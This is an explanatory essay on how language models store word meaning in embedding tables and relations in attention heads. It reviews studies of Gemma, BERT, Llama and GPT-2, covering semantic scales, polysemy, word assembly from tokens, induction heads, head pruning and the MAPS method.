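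Word2vec tables stand alone, whereas the table in a language model feeds a stack of layers that could do most of the work. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the tables of three Gemma 3 models from Google, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They relied on the fact that opposites have similar rows with a small but informative difference. For a scale such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites, computed the difference between the two rows in each pair, scaled every difference to length one and averaged them:

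d = (1/10) × sum over pairs of (row₊ − row₋) / ‖row₊ − row₋‖

A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its row and d. No text passes through the model, so the scores depend only on the parameters.

The human ratings came from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. The comparison used 301 words and 28 scales, after excluding words that are not single tokens and scales that were redundant or hard to measure. The correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. At 0.7, the table's scores account for about half of the variation in the ratings, and at 0.3, about a tenth. Kozlowski and colleagues call this a strong correspondence given how noisy such ratings are, which seems fair for the upper end of the range.

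Human ratings of words on different scales tend to be correlated. Researchers have known since the 1950s that three dimensions capture most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or still). The embedding tables have a similar structure. The first three principal components of the models' scores account for 40% to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. The first component is clearly evaluation and the third is roughly activity, but the second is closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other. The correlations between scales also resemble those in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets for the surveyed words and 0.73 for the full vocabulary.

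These percentages refer to the 28 scores, not to the thousands of dimensions in the table. The scales cover connotations, which are only a small part of a word's meaning. Knowing how bad or active people consider "thief" doesn't tell you that thieves steal. So the result shows that three dimensions carry a good part of what people feel about words, but not how much of the rest of their meaning the table holds.

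Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They moved a word's row along the direction of one scale by 35% of the row's length, then rescaled it to its original length. They then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. When they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, the model also became more likely to associate it with "kind". These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions. They were clear in all three models and largest in the smallest, at about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales.

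Gemma 3 uses the same table for input and output, so editing a word's row also changes how the model scores that word as a prediction. This can't explain the result, because the experimenters compared only the probabilities of the two opposites, whose rows stayed the same. The edit must have affected those probabilities from the input side, through the layers. The shared table does leave some doubt about why the rows agree with human ratings. But the researchers found similar, moderately weaker patterns in a group of models that includes Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which have separate input and output tables.

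The side effects matter to anyone who adjusts a model by editing its vectors. An earlier approach, whitening, reduces them by transforming the table so that its directions overlap less. But when Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth. Some of the overlap between "beautiful" and "kind" is evidently part of what the words mean to people, so an edit that separates the two completely also loses information.

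### Why the nearest rows are often the same word again

A simpler check is to list the nearest neighbours of a row, and the tables do less well on it. Shravan did this for six models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek-V3, the five closest rows to "run" are all versions of "run" with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark, and none are "running", "runner" or "ran". For two groups of probe words where the measurement is cleanest, about two thirds of the five nearest rows were such variants.

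Neighbours that share a spelling fit the distributional account well, although they seem to count against the three-part reading. An ordinary model receives only a token's row number, not its letters, so nothing in the input indicates that "run" and "RUN" are the same word. Their rows can only have become similar because people use them in similar ways. A vocabulary may also contain half a dozen versions of a common word, which crowd other words out of the five nearest neighbours that Shravan looked at. In a small model that he trained, the ten nearest rows to "nation" included "world", "population", "regime" and "establishment" along with two variants of "nation".

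The clustering is a drawback when capital letters change the meaning. "Swift" is a programming language from Apple and "SWIFT" is a network that banks use for payments, but a trained table tends to place them close together. The layers must then use the surrounding text to distinguish them.

### One row for all the senses of "bank"

The same problem arises with any word that has several senses, such as "bank", which has the same row in "central bank" and "river bank". Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied what such a vector contains. Under their model of how text arises, as Svozil (2026) summarises it in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, the vector for a word is approximately an average of hypothetical vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is:

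v(bank) ≈ p₁ v(finance) + p₂ v(river) + p₃ v(seat)

Suppose 70% of uses are about finance, 20% about rivers and 10% about seats, and the three sense vectors have length one and are mutually perpendicular. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the financial sense, 0.27 with the river sense and 0.14 with the seat sense. The row contains all three senses, but the most common one dominates, and you can't tell from the row which sense is meant in a particular sentence.

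Arora and colleagues' result is about word2vec-style vectors, and the rows of a transformer's embedding table need not follow it exactly. Unlike word2vec, a transformer has attention heads that bring in information from earlier tokens, so after a few layers the vector at "bank" can differ between "central bank" and "river bank". The sense a word has in a particular sentence is therefore never in the table. Sometimes it isn't in the vector at the word either, because heads can't use information from later positions. In "The bank of the river", the vector at "bank" can't depend on "river", so any correction has to happen at a later position.

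### Words split into several tokens

Many words don't have their own row in the ordinary embedding table, because the tokenizer cuts them into pieces. "Unhappiness", for example, might become "un", "h" and "appiness". To treat "unhappiness" as a word, a model has to put the pieces together itself. Some 2026 models also have extra tables with rows for short runs of tokens.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word in their early and middle layers. They gave the 32-layer Llama 2 7B real words made of several tokens and nonsense words made by shuffling the same kinds of tokens. A simple classifier using the layer 13 vector at the last token could tell the two groups apart with 89% accuracy. At the second-last token its accuracy was only 61%, so it was mostly detecting the completed word and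 not just a familiar sequence of tokens.

They then split words that do have their own row, such as "cats", into arbitrary pieces such as "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the row for the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced a typing error instead, the figure was about 40%. Words without a row have nothing in the table to be compared with, so the researchers inserted the vector at the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the pieces. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64% of words. For 23%, it failed with vectors from every layer, so the model may have no unified representation of these words.

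The group tested which parameters assemble the word by switching off feed-forward outputs that resembled the complete word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of split words that the model reconstructed fell from 85% to 18%, while switching off the same number of random feed-forward outputs made little difference. This test is slightly circular, since the group both chose the outputs and measured the result by similarity to the word. A second test is more convincing because it measured whether the model could name the capitals of countries whose names the group had split in two. The model answered 88% correctly with nothing switched off, 74% with random feed-forward outputs switched off, and 41% with the outputs that matched the country's name switched off.

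Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked more closely at how attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to this process. They also used Llama 2 7B and words that have their own row in the table, so they could compare the vectors for the split and intact versions of each word. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the two vectors near the end of the model. This similarity also predicts the model's behaviour. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

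Some splits work much better than others. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" (similarity 0.91) but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Busigin and Pinter collected 6,409 such pairs of words that share their last piece. Both words start from the same row of the embedding table at that piece, so any difference between them there must come through attention. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another. Copying the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final vector 53% of the way towards a successful reconstruction of "poor". No other single component in any layer had as large an effect. The same operation on ordinary phrases that share a last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect.

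They also collected 6,254 pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" (from "fo" and "lder") and "food" (from "fo" and "od"). Attention brings almost the same information from "fo" in both cases, and copying its output closed 1% of the gap. Copying the second layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. The two figures of 53% come from different sets of words, so they are not shares of one total. Together they suggest that attention carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the piece already there.

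Three attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Their effect depended on the value vectors they carried from the first piece, and changing their queries, keys or attention weights made almost no difference. The heads' output vectors pointed only slightly towards the row for the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05. So the heads give the last position only partial information about the word, which the feed-forward layer can use.

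Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer as then retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree. They multiplied the layer's output by factors between 0 and 4, saw the similarity change smoothly, and concluded that the layer doesn't perform a discrete lookup. This experiment doesn't seem to settle the matter, because scaling a looked-up vector would also produce a smooth change. A better test would be to vary the layer's input and check whether its output jumps from one word to another.

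The division of labour looks robust. Busigin and Pinter found it in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models that encode relative positions by rotating the queries and keys, as Llama does, needed one to five layers, while models with a learned table of positions needed five to ten. In Llama 2, words cut into six pieces took only about four more layers than words cut into two, partly because the pieces in between pass information along. The main gap in the evidence is that the researchers artificially split words that all have their own rows in the embedding table. Rare words and technical terms, which tokenizers do split, have no intact version to compare with.

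Kaplan and colleagues took Llama 2's internal vectors for words that it normally splits into pieces, converted them with a learned linear map, and added them to the input and output tables as new rows. After a short training run that adjusted only the new rows, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, almost the same as the original model's 52.2%. When they made the new rows by averaging the rows of the pieces, accuracy was 47.3%. This is some evidence that the meaning of a split word is more than the average of what the table holds for its pieces, and that the model's layers supply the difference.

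### Models with tables that hold no learned meanings

If layers can build the meaning of "unhappiness" from three pieces, perhaps they could do the same for every word. Bochkov (2025) tested this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* by drawing each token as a small black-and-white image and compressing the image into a vector. These vectors replaced the learned table and stayed fixed throughout training. Tokens that look alike have similar rows, whatever they mean. Models with up to 0.5 billion parameters learned almost as fast with these tables as with ordinary ones. The model still learned with images of random noise, but took five to ten times as long.

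Bochkov also reported that the picture-based model scored 22.3% on MMLU, an exam in many subjects with four options per question, against 11.4% for the model with an ordinary table. He suggested that an ordinary table does worse because it must represent both the form of a token and its meaning. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they can't show that one model knows more than the other, and the lower score may only reflect trouble with the format of the answers.

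In later experiments, Bochkov (2026, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*) uses an even simpler table, which gives each token its vocabulary number in binary. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens needs 16 digits, which repeat until they fill the vector. Token 5 is 4 + 1, so two of its 16 digits are ones. When the first layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, the result is the sum of one learned vector for each digit that is a one. Training can't adjust the result for "dog" without also changing the results for thousands of other tokens that have a one in the same position.

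Models with about half a billion parameters performed about equally well with this design and with a learned table. Over three training runs each, their average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 2.36 with this design and 2.44 with a learned table. Runs of the same model differed by more than that.

At a larger scale, the learned table did better. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model had a learned table, and the other four used versions of the binary code.

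| Test | Learned table | Fixed codes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likely continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% | 25% |
| PIQA (choose the sensible way to do something) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% | 50% |
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% | near 0% |

On HellaSwag, the models with fixed codes kept between 81% and 86% of the learned model's advantage over guessing. That is a lot for models whose input contains no information about meaning, but the learned table was clearly useful. More training didn't close the gap. On LAMBADA, the best of the four was 1.5 points behind the learned model about halfway through training and 3.2 points behind at the end. On HellaSwag, the learned model was better at the halfway point than any of the others were at the end.

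The fixed-code models may have scored lower because removing the table made them smaller. To check this, Bochkov gave one of them an extra block, which brought it within 2% of the learned model's size, but it still scored lower on all three tests. Token numbers are also not completely arbitrary, because many tokenizers number common tokens first. A version that scrambled the digits scored less than one point below the plain code on HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Bochkov trained only one model of each kind, so differences this small could be chance, but the gap between the learned table and all four alternatives is harder to attribute to chance.

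Shravan's Kronecker embeddings are a compromise between a fixed table and a learned one. They represent a token by the byte (roughly, the letter) at each position. The token "run" becomes a vector with three non-zero entries, for r in first place, u in second and n in third, and a single learned matrix converts this vector to the width of the model. The vectors for "separate" and the misspelling "seperate", which share seven of eight letters, have a cosine similarity of 0.88 before that conversion, while those for "run" and "RUN" have a similarity of zero. The method doesn't distinguish a typing error from a different word, so "compute" and "commute" are also close, at 0.86.

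In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this input gave a 2.5% lower prediction error than an ordinary table, consistently over three training runs. However, the ordinary model was tied, while the Kronecker model had a separate output table and 3.1 million more learned parameters overall. Some or all of the gain could come from untying, and Shravan acknowledges that he didn't train an untied ordinary model for comparison. A clearer benefit is resistance to typing errors. A single wrong letter in the prompt left the top prediction unchanged in 55.5% of cases, against 47.3% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model seemed slightly better on facts. It completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", while the Kronecker model completed it with "the duchy of Paris", but a few sampled sentences from models this small are weak evidence.

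Bochkov's 2025 experiments show that a transformer's layers can build up word meanings when the embedding table contains none. He concluded that semantics is "not a property of the embedding matrix", but this goes further than his experiments support, because a model that has a learned table may still use it. Gemma 3 evidently does, since moving the row for one word changed the model's answers about that word. Bochkov's own larger models also did worse without a learned table, when they should have done as well if the table were as unimportant as he suggested.

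The binary-code and Kronecker models also kept one table of learned word vectors, at the output. In Bochkov's larger models, this table has 100.7 million parameters, with a separate row for each of 49,152 tokens, and training can still place words with similar uses near each other there. The experiments therefore show only that a model can work without learned word vectors at its input, not that it can work without any.

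## Do attention heads hold relations between words and concepts?

A row of the embedding table represents a single token, so it can't show that "capital" belongs with "France" in a particular sentence. The three-part reading places relations in the attention heads. A head's query-key part could link related words in the text, and its value-output part could contain general relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. Researchers have found heads of both kinds. They have also found that removing many of a model's heads can do little damage, and that removing the heads that match a relation severely impairs some models but barely affects others.

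### Heads that follow grammar

The dot product that determines how much position t reads from position s can be rewritten as

q_t · k_s = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s

W_Q and W_K therefore act as one matrix that scores every pair of vectors. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of ways to study and adjust the internals of language models, calls this matrix the QK unit. If the matrix gives a high score whenever one vector belongs to a verb and the other to its object, the head links verbs with their objects, whatever the words are.

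In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) searched for such heads in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words rather than continuing a text, so its heads can attend to words both before and after a given word. The version they studied has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They took newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations and treated each head as a simple classifier, whose prediction for a given word is the other word that gets the most attention. For comparison, they calculated how often the correct word is at a fixed distance, such as two words to the left.

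| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun ("the" to "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object to its verb ("apple" to "ate") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor to the thing possessed ("her" to "book") | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to its verb ("she" to "ate") | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("stock" to "market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

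Nobody trained BERT to mark objects or articles, so the high scores are good evidence that some heads learn grammatical relations, although no head did well at grammar as a whole. However, each row of the table shows the best of 144 heads, and the best of so many will do fairly well by luck. Luck could easily explain the 0.2-point lead for pairs like "stock market", but not the 47-point lead for objects.

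One head also links expressions that refer to the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word and 69% for a small system of hand-written rules.

To measure how much information the heads hold together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that weighted all the attention patterns according to the words involved. It found the word that each word depends on grammatically in 77% of cases. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, mentions a suggestion that even the verb-object relation is spread over several heads.

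Much of BERT's attention is unrelated to grammar. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it goes to a marker that separates pieces of text. The head that links objects to verbs mostly attends to this marker when the current word isn't a noun. This is probably because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no word fits the relation. Clark and colleagues calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the marker would hardly affect BERT's predictions.

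### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Attention can also link words that have no grammatical connection. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces Harriet Vance and later mentions "Harriet" again, and that each name is one token. Two heads in different layers can then predict "Vance":

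1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Vance" reads from the position just before it. It adds to the residual stream at "Vance" the information that the previous token was "Harriet".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harriet" has a query that matches keys containing "the previous token was Harriet". The key at "Vance" contains this, so the head attends to "Vance".
3. The value-output part of the induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the score for "Vance" as the next token.

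The mechanism needs two layers because the keys in step 2 depend on what the earlier head wrote in step 1. One-layer models do not develop induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and its output has to raise that token's score. Random sequences are a good test because the model could not have learned from its training text which token comes next. The parameters of an induction head therefore hold a procedure for using relations in the text. The procedure works for names the model has never seen together, so the parameters need not hold any fact about a person such as Harriet Vance.

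Olsson and colleagues trained and examined 34 models to find out how much induction heads matter. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses what it has read. Most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced it. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for large models with feed-forward layers is mostly correlational, so other mechanisms that develop at the same time could explain part of the improvement. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the heads take longer to emerge when the training texts are longer.

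The connection between the two heads is visible in the parameters alone. In GPT-2 small, each head has vectors of 64 numbers and the residual stream has 768, so a head can only write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and its keys can only read from another. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two such subspaces overlap by adding up the squared cosines of the angles between them:

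overlap = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The result is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of this size would score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, only two pairs of heads had a large overlap between what the earlier head writes and what the later head uses for its keys. Each pair consisted of one of the two main previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. GPT-2 small also has large overlaps between previous-token heads and induction heads. But two of its heads overlap with the keys of many later heads, so a large overlap doesn't always mean that two heads work together on a specific task.

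### How many heads a model can lose

If heads hold important relations, removing them should do damage. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this on translation models. Such a model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoders had 48 heads. The researchers multiplied the output of each head by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate that stayed open:

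training loss = translation loss + λ × (expected number of open gates)

A larger λ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads from the English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, which are simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

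Most of the heads that survived longest had recognisable functions. Some attended to the word next to the current one, and others followed grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. After the group removed about two thirds of the heads, the remaining 17 still performed all these functions.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. They switched off each of the 96 encoder heads in a large translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. Removing many heads together did more damage, but the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and a version of BERT about 40%, before performance dropped sharply.

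Differences in method explain part of the gap between 20% and Voita and colleagues' 79%. Voita and colleagues let the remaining encoder parameters adapt during pruning, so the surviving heads could take over some functions of the removed ones. They also removed heads only from the encoder, whereas Michel and colleagues included the heads through which the decoder reads the source sentence. Removing those heads harms translation much more. Leaving a single head in the last such layer lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points, from about 36.

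If a model still works without a head, that is weak evidence that the head holds nothing, because another head may do the same job. Voita and colleagues found several heads that followed the same grammatical relation. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies this redundancy in a simplified mathematical model whose heads must find a set number of hidden features. With modified versions of softmax that let irrelevant heads reduce their attention, the model needed roughly one head per feature. If it had eight heads and two features, about six heads would be removable. Language is far more complicated, but the result suggests that removable heads may be spares, in which case removing them provides little evidence about whether the other heads hold relations.

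### Does an attention pattern explain the output?

A head can attend to a related word without affecting the model's answer. In the earlier example, a head at "is" gives "France" a weight of 0.76 and "capital" 0.24. If the two positions had the same value vector, the mixture would equal that vector whatever the weights. An attention diagram would show a much larger weight on "France", but the difference in weights would not affect the result.

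Jain and Wallace made a broader version of this objection in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied older neural networks that use attention to classify texts such as film reviews. For each text, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left its output almost unchanged, and they often found some. They argued that if the model would still classify a review as positive while attending to other words, its attention to "brilliant" can't be the explanation for that classification.

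*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied a few months later that Jain and Wallace had treated the attention weights as independent of the parameters that compute them, and had searched for new weights for each text separately. A real model uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text, so finding alternative weights for one review doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative patterns did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, but also concludes that researchers should be extremely careful about what they infer from attention patterns.

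The objection only slightly weakens the claim that some heads link related words, because that claim is only about which words the heads attend to. It is a stronger objection to inferring from Clark and colleagues' results that BERT relies on these links. BERT attends heavily to the separator marker, for example, with little effect on its output. Voita and colleagues' pruning is better evidence about what a model relies on, because the training kept heads that follow grammar when it could have kept others.

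### Reading a relation from a head's parameters

An attention pattern shows only which tokens a head takes information from. To find out whether the head contains a general relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals, researchers have to examine its output. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces a method called MAPS that does this without running the model on any text.

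Suppose a head at the last position of "The capital of France is" gives all its attention to "France", and that the vector there is still the row from the embedding table, e_France. Following Elhelo and Geva, we can write this vector as a row and combine the value and output matrices into one matrix, W_VO. The head then adds e_France W_VO to the residual stream. The output table U has a column u_Paris, which turns a vector into a score for "Paris". Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the head's contribution to that score is

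M(France, Paris) = e_France W_VO u_Paris

If the head gave "France" a weight of 0.76 instead of 1, the contribution would be 0.76 times as large. Doing this for every pair of tokens at once gives

M = E W_VO U

where E is the whole embedding table. M has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Its row for "France" lists how much the head raises or lowers the score of every possible next token when it reads "France".

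A small example with made-up vectors shows how such a matrix can contain a relation. Let the first two numbers stand for France and Egypt, and let the third be 1 for a country and −1 for a city. The embedding and output tables use the same vectors:

France = (1, 0, 1),  Egypt = (0, 1, 1),  Paris = (1, 0, −1),  Cairo = (0, 1, −1)

Suppose W_VO keeps the first two numbers and reverses the sign of the third. It turns France into (1, 0, −1), so the scores in the row for France are 2 for Paris, 1 for Cairo, 0 for France and −1 for Egypt. The highest score in the row for Egypt is 2, for Cairo. If W_VO left all three numbers unchanged, each country's highest score would be for its own name, and the head would be a copying head.

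In this example, the head stores how to get from a country to its capital, but the tables store the information that Paris goes with France and Cairo with Egypt. The same could be true of real heads and their tables, since word2vec's tables also seem to hold some information about capitals. A high entry in M is therefore evidence about the head and the two tables together.

In GPT-2 small, M also has 50,257² entries, about 2.5 billion, while the value and output matrices of one head have only 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 parameters. These parameters can't determine each entry independently, so a head is better suited to storing a regular relation that holds for many words than a long list of unrelated pairs.

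Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of reading a head, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extended it to a transformer's other parameters. MAPS applies it to all the heads in a model.

### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva collected pairs of words for 20 relations. Five are procedures, such as copying a word or finding its first letter. Five concern knowledge, such as country to capital and product to company. Eight are linguistic, such as adjective to comparative ("big" to "bigger"), and two are translations, from English into French and Spanish. They studied GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

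For a relation R with a set of word pairs D, a head's relation score is

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs (s, t) in D with t among the k highest scores in row s of M) / (number of pairs in D)

For most relations, k was 10, but for the Llama models it was 25 because their larger vocabularies contain more versions of each word. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. With the 32 country-capital pairs they used for Pythia, a head needed to have the capital among its top ten tokens for at least five countries.

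The 15% threshold is fairly low, so they tested it on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real W_VO matrices in each layer. In five of the models, none of the random matrices passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. The threshold therefore separates trained heads from random ones. A harder test would be to replace W_VO with a matrix that copies its input. If "Paris" is close to "France" in the tables, a head that copies "France" might put "Paris" among its top ten outputs without containing the relation.

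Some heads score far above the threshold. In Pythia 12B, one head has the right capital among its top ten tokens for 97% of the countries, and another gets the following year right for every year tested. The best country-capital head in Llama 3.1 8B scores 49%. Usually many heads pass, mostly in the middle and upper layers. For countries and capitals, the number ranges from 5 in Llama 3.1 8B to 60 in GPT-2 xl. For homophones, such as "steal" and "steel", two heads pass in Llama 3.1 70B and none in the other five models.

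MAPS also detects heads that suppress the word that a relation pairs with the input. In GPT-2 xl, 19 heads give a country's capital one of the lowest scores in that country's row. Such a head contains the relation as much as one that promotes the capital, although it makes the model less likely to give the right answer.

The relation scores come from parameters alone, so Elhelo and Geva checked them against what the heads do with real text. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output at the last token by the output table, and measured how often the right answer was among the top k tokens. They correlated this frequency with the relation score φ across all heads in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, when they forced each head to attend only to the last token, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations they could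 test. The exceptions were a word's last letter (0.67), the company behind a product (0.46) and the place where someone works (0.44). For the last two, no head implements the relation strongly.

### Removing the relation heads

Correlations show that MAPS predicts what heads write, but the model might not use it. Elhelo and Geva therefore switched off the highest-scoring heads for each relation, in order, and tested the model on prompts that require the relation, such as "The capital of France is". For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and they also tested the model on other relations that mostly use different heads. For countries and capitals, they found the following accuracies:

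| Model | Heads removed | Before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% | 71%, 72% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45 | 97% | 0% | 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Pythia 12B | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 89% | 22% | 91% | 87%, 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% | 93%, 94% |

Removing 75 of Pythia 12B's 1,440 heads, about 5%, destroyed its ability to name capitals but did not reduce its accuracy on two control relations. However, only 31 heads in this model pass the 15% threshold for countries and capitals, so most of the removed heads did not count as implementing the relation. The relation seems to depend on a few strong heads and many weak ones, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

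Other relations gave weaker results. In Pythia 12B, accuracy at copying fell only from 100% to 68%. Removing the heads for comparatives reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on the control tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%, so some of those heads evidently contribute to other tasks too. Llama 3.1 70B was hardly affected in several cases. Removing 133 heads reduced its accuracy at naming countries' official languages only from 96% to 90%, and removing 154 did not change its accuracy with pronouns. For these relations, the largest model must also be able to get the answer from weaker heads, its feed-forward layers, or both.

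Even a fall to zero doesn't prove that the heads themselves turn "France" into "Paris". The experimenters switched off the heads' outputs only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The same fall could occur if the heads only carried information about France to that position and a feed-forward layer then supplied "Paris". The way Elhelo and Geva chose the heads makes this less likely, since a high relation score means that a head's output already favours the capital. But layers before the head may have helped by adding information about Paris to the vector at "France", and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

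MAPS itself depends on a feed-forward layer. For every model except Llama 3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva passed the rows of the embedding table through the model's first feed-forward layer before multiplying them by W_VO. Heads in the first layer come before that feed-forward layer, so for those heads they used the rows unchanged. They found that Llama 3.1 70B gave better results without this step. For the other five models, the method finds a relation between the output of a feed-forward layer and the output table, which makes it harder to attribute the relation to the attention head alone.

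### What the token matrix can't show

M has rows only for words that are single tokens, so Elhelo and Geva discarded all other pairs. To see whether this exclusion mattered, they tested 11 relations with multi-token words in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the relation scores from single tokens predicted what the heads did with multi-token words about as well as with single-token words, or better. This fits the finding that early layers combine the pieces of a word at its last token, where later heads can treat it like any other word. M has no entries for relations between ideas that take several words to express, such as an idiom and its meaning.

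Many heads implement more than one relation. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that matched any relation matched relations from at least two of the four groups, compared with 11% in both Llama models. Using MAPS, Elhelo and Geva also found all the heads that earlier studies had identified as copying names or producing capitals. Every one of them had additional functions, so a label like "the capital head" is usually too simple.

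A head can also behave differently in different contexts. When Elhelo and Geva let the heads in Llama 3.1 8B attend to the whole prompt, the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, while the one for capitals stayed at 0.85. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.89 to 0.60. W_VO is the same in every context, but which tokens the head attends to depends on its query-key part, which MAPS leaves out. A complete description of a head that maps countries to capitals would have to include when it attends to a country as well as what it outputs for one.

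The researchers also chose the 20 relations themselves. To look for others, they found the 30 tokens that each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B amplifies most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and prompted GPT-4o to identify any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads. Some were unexpected, such as a head that maps periods of time to longer ones, from day to month and from year to decade. GPT-4o described patterns for 60% to 96% of the heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads may do work that can't be described simply in terms of output tokens. The percentages are only rough, because human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases.

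### Where models represent synonyms and opposites

MAPS looks for relations in heads, so it can't show whether other parts of the model hold them too. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared the parts directly. They put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad". The pairs were synonyms, opposites, a word and a more general or more specific one, or unrelated words. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise the relation from the output of an attention layer, the output of a feed-forward layer, or the residual stream after the whole block.

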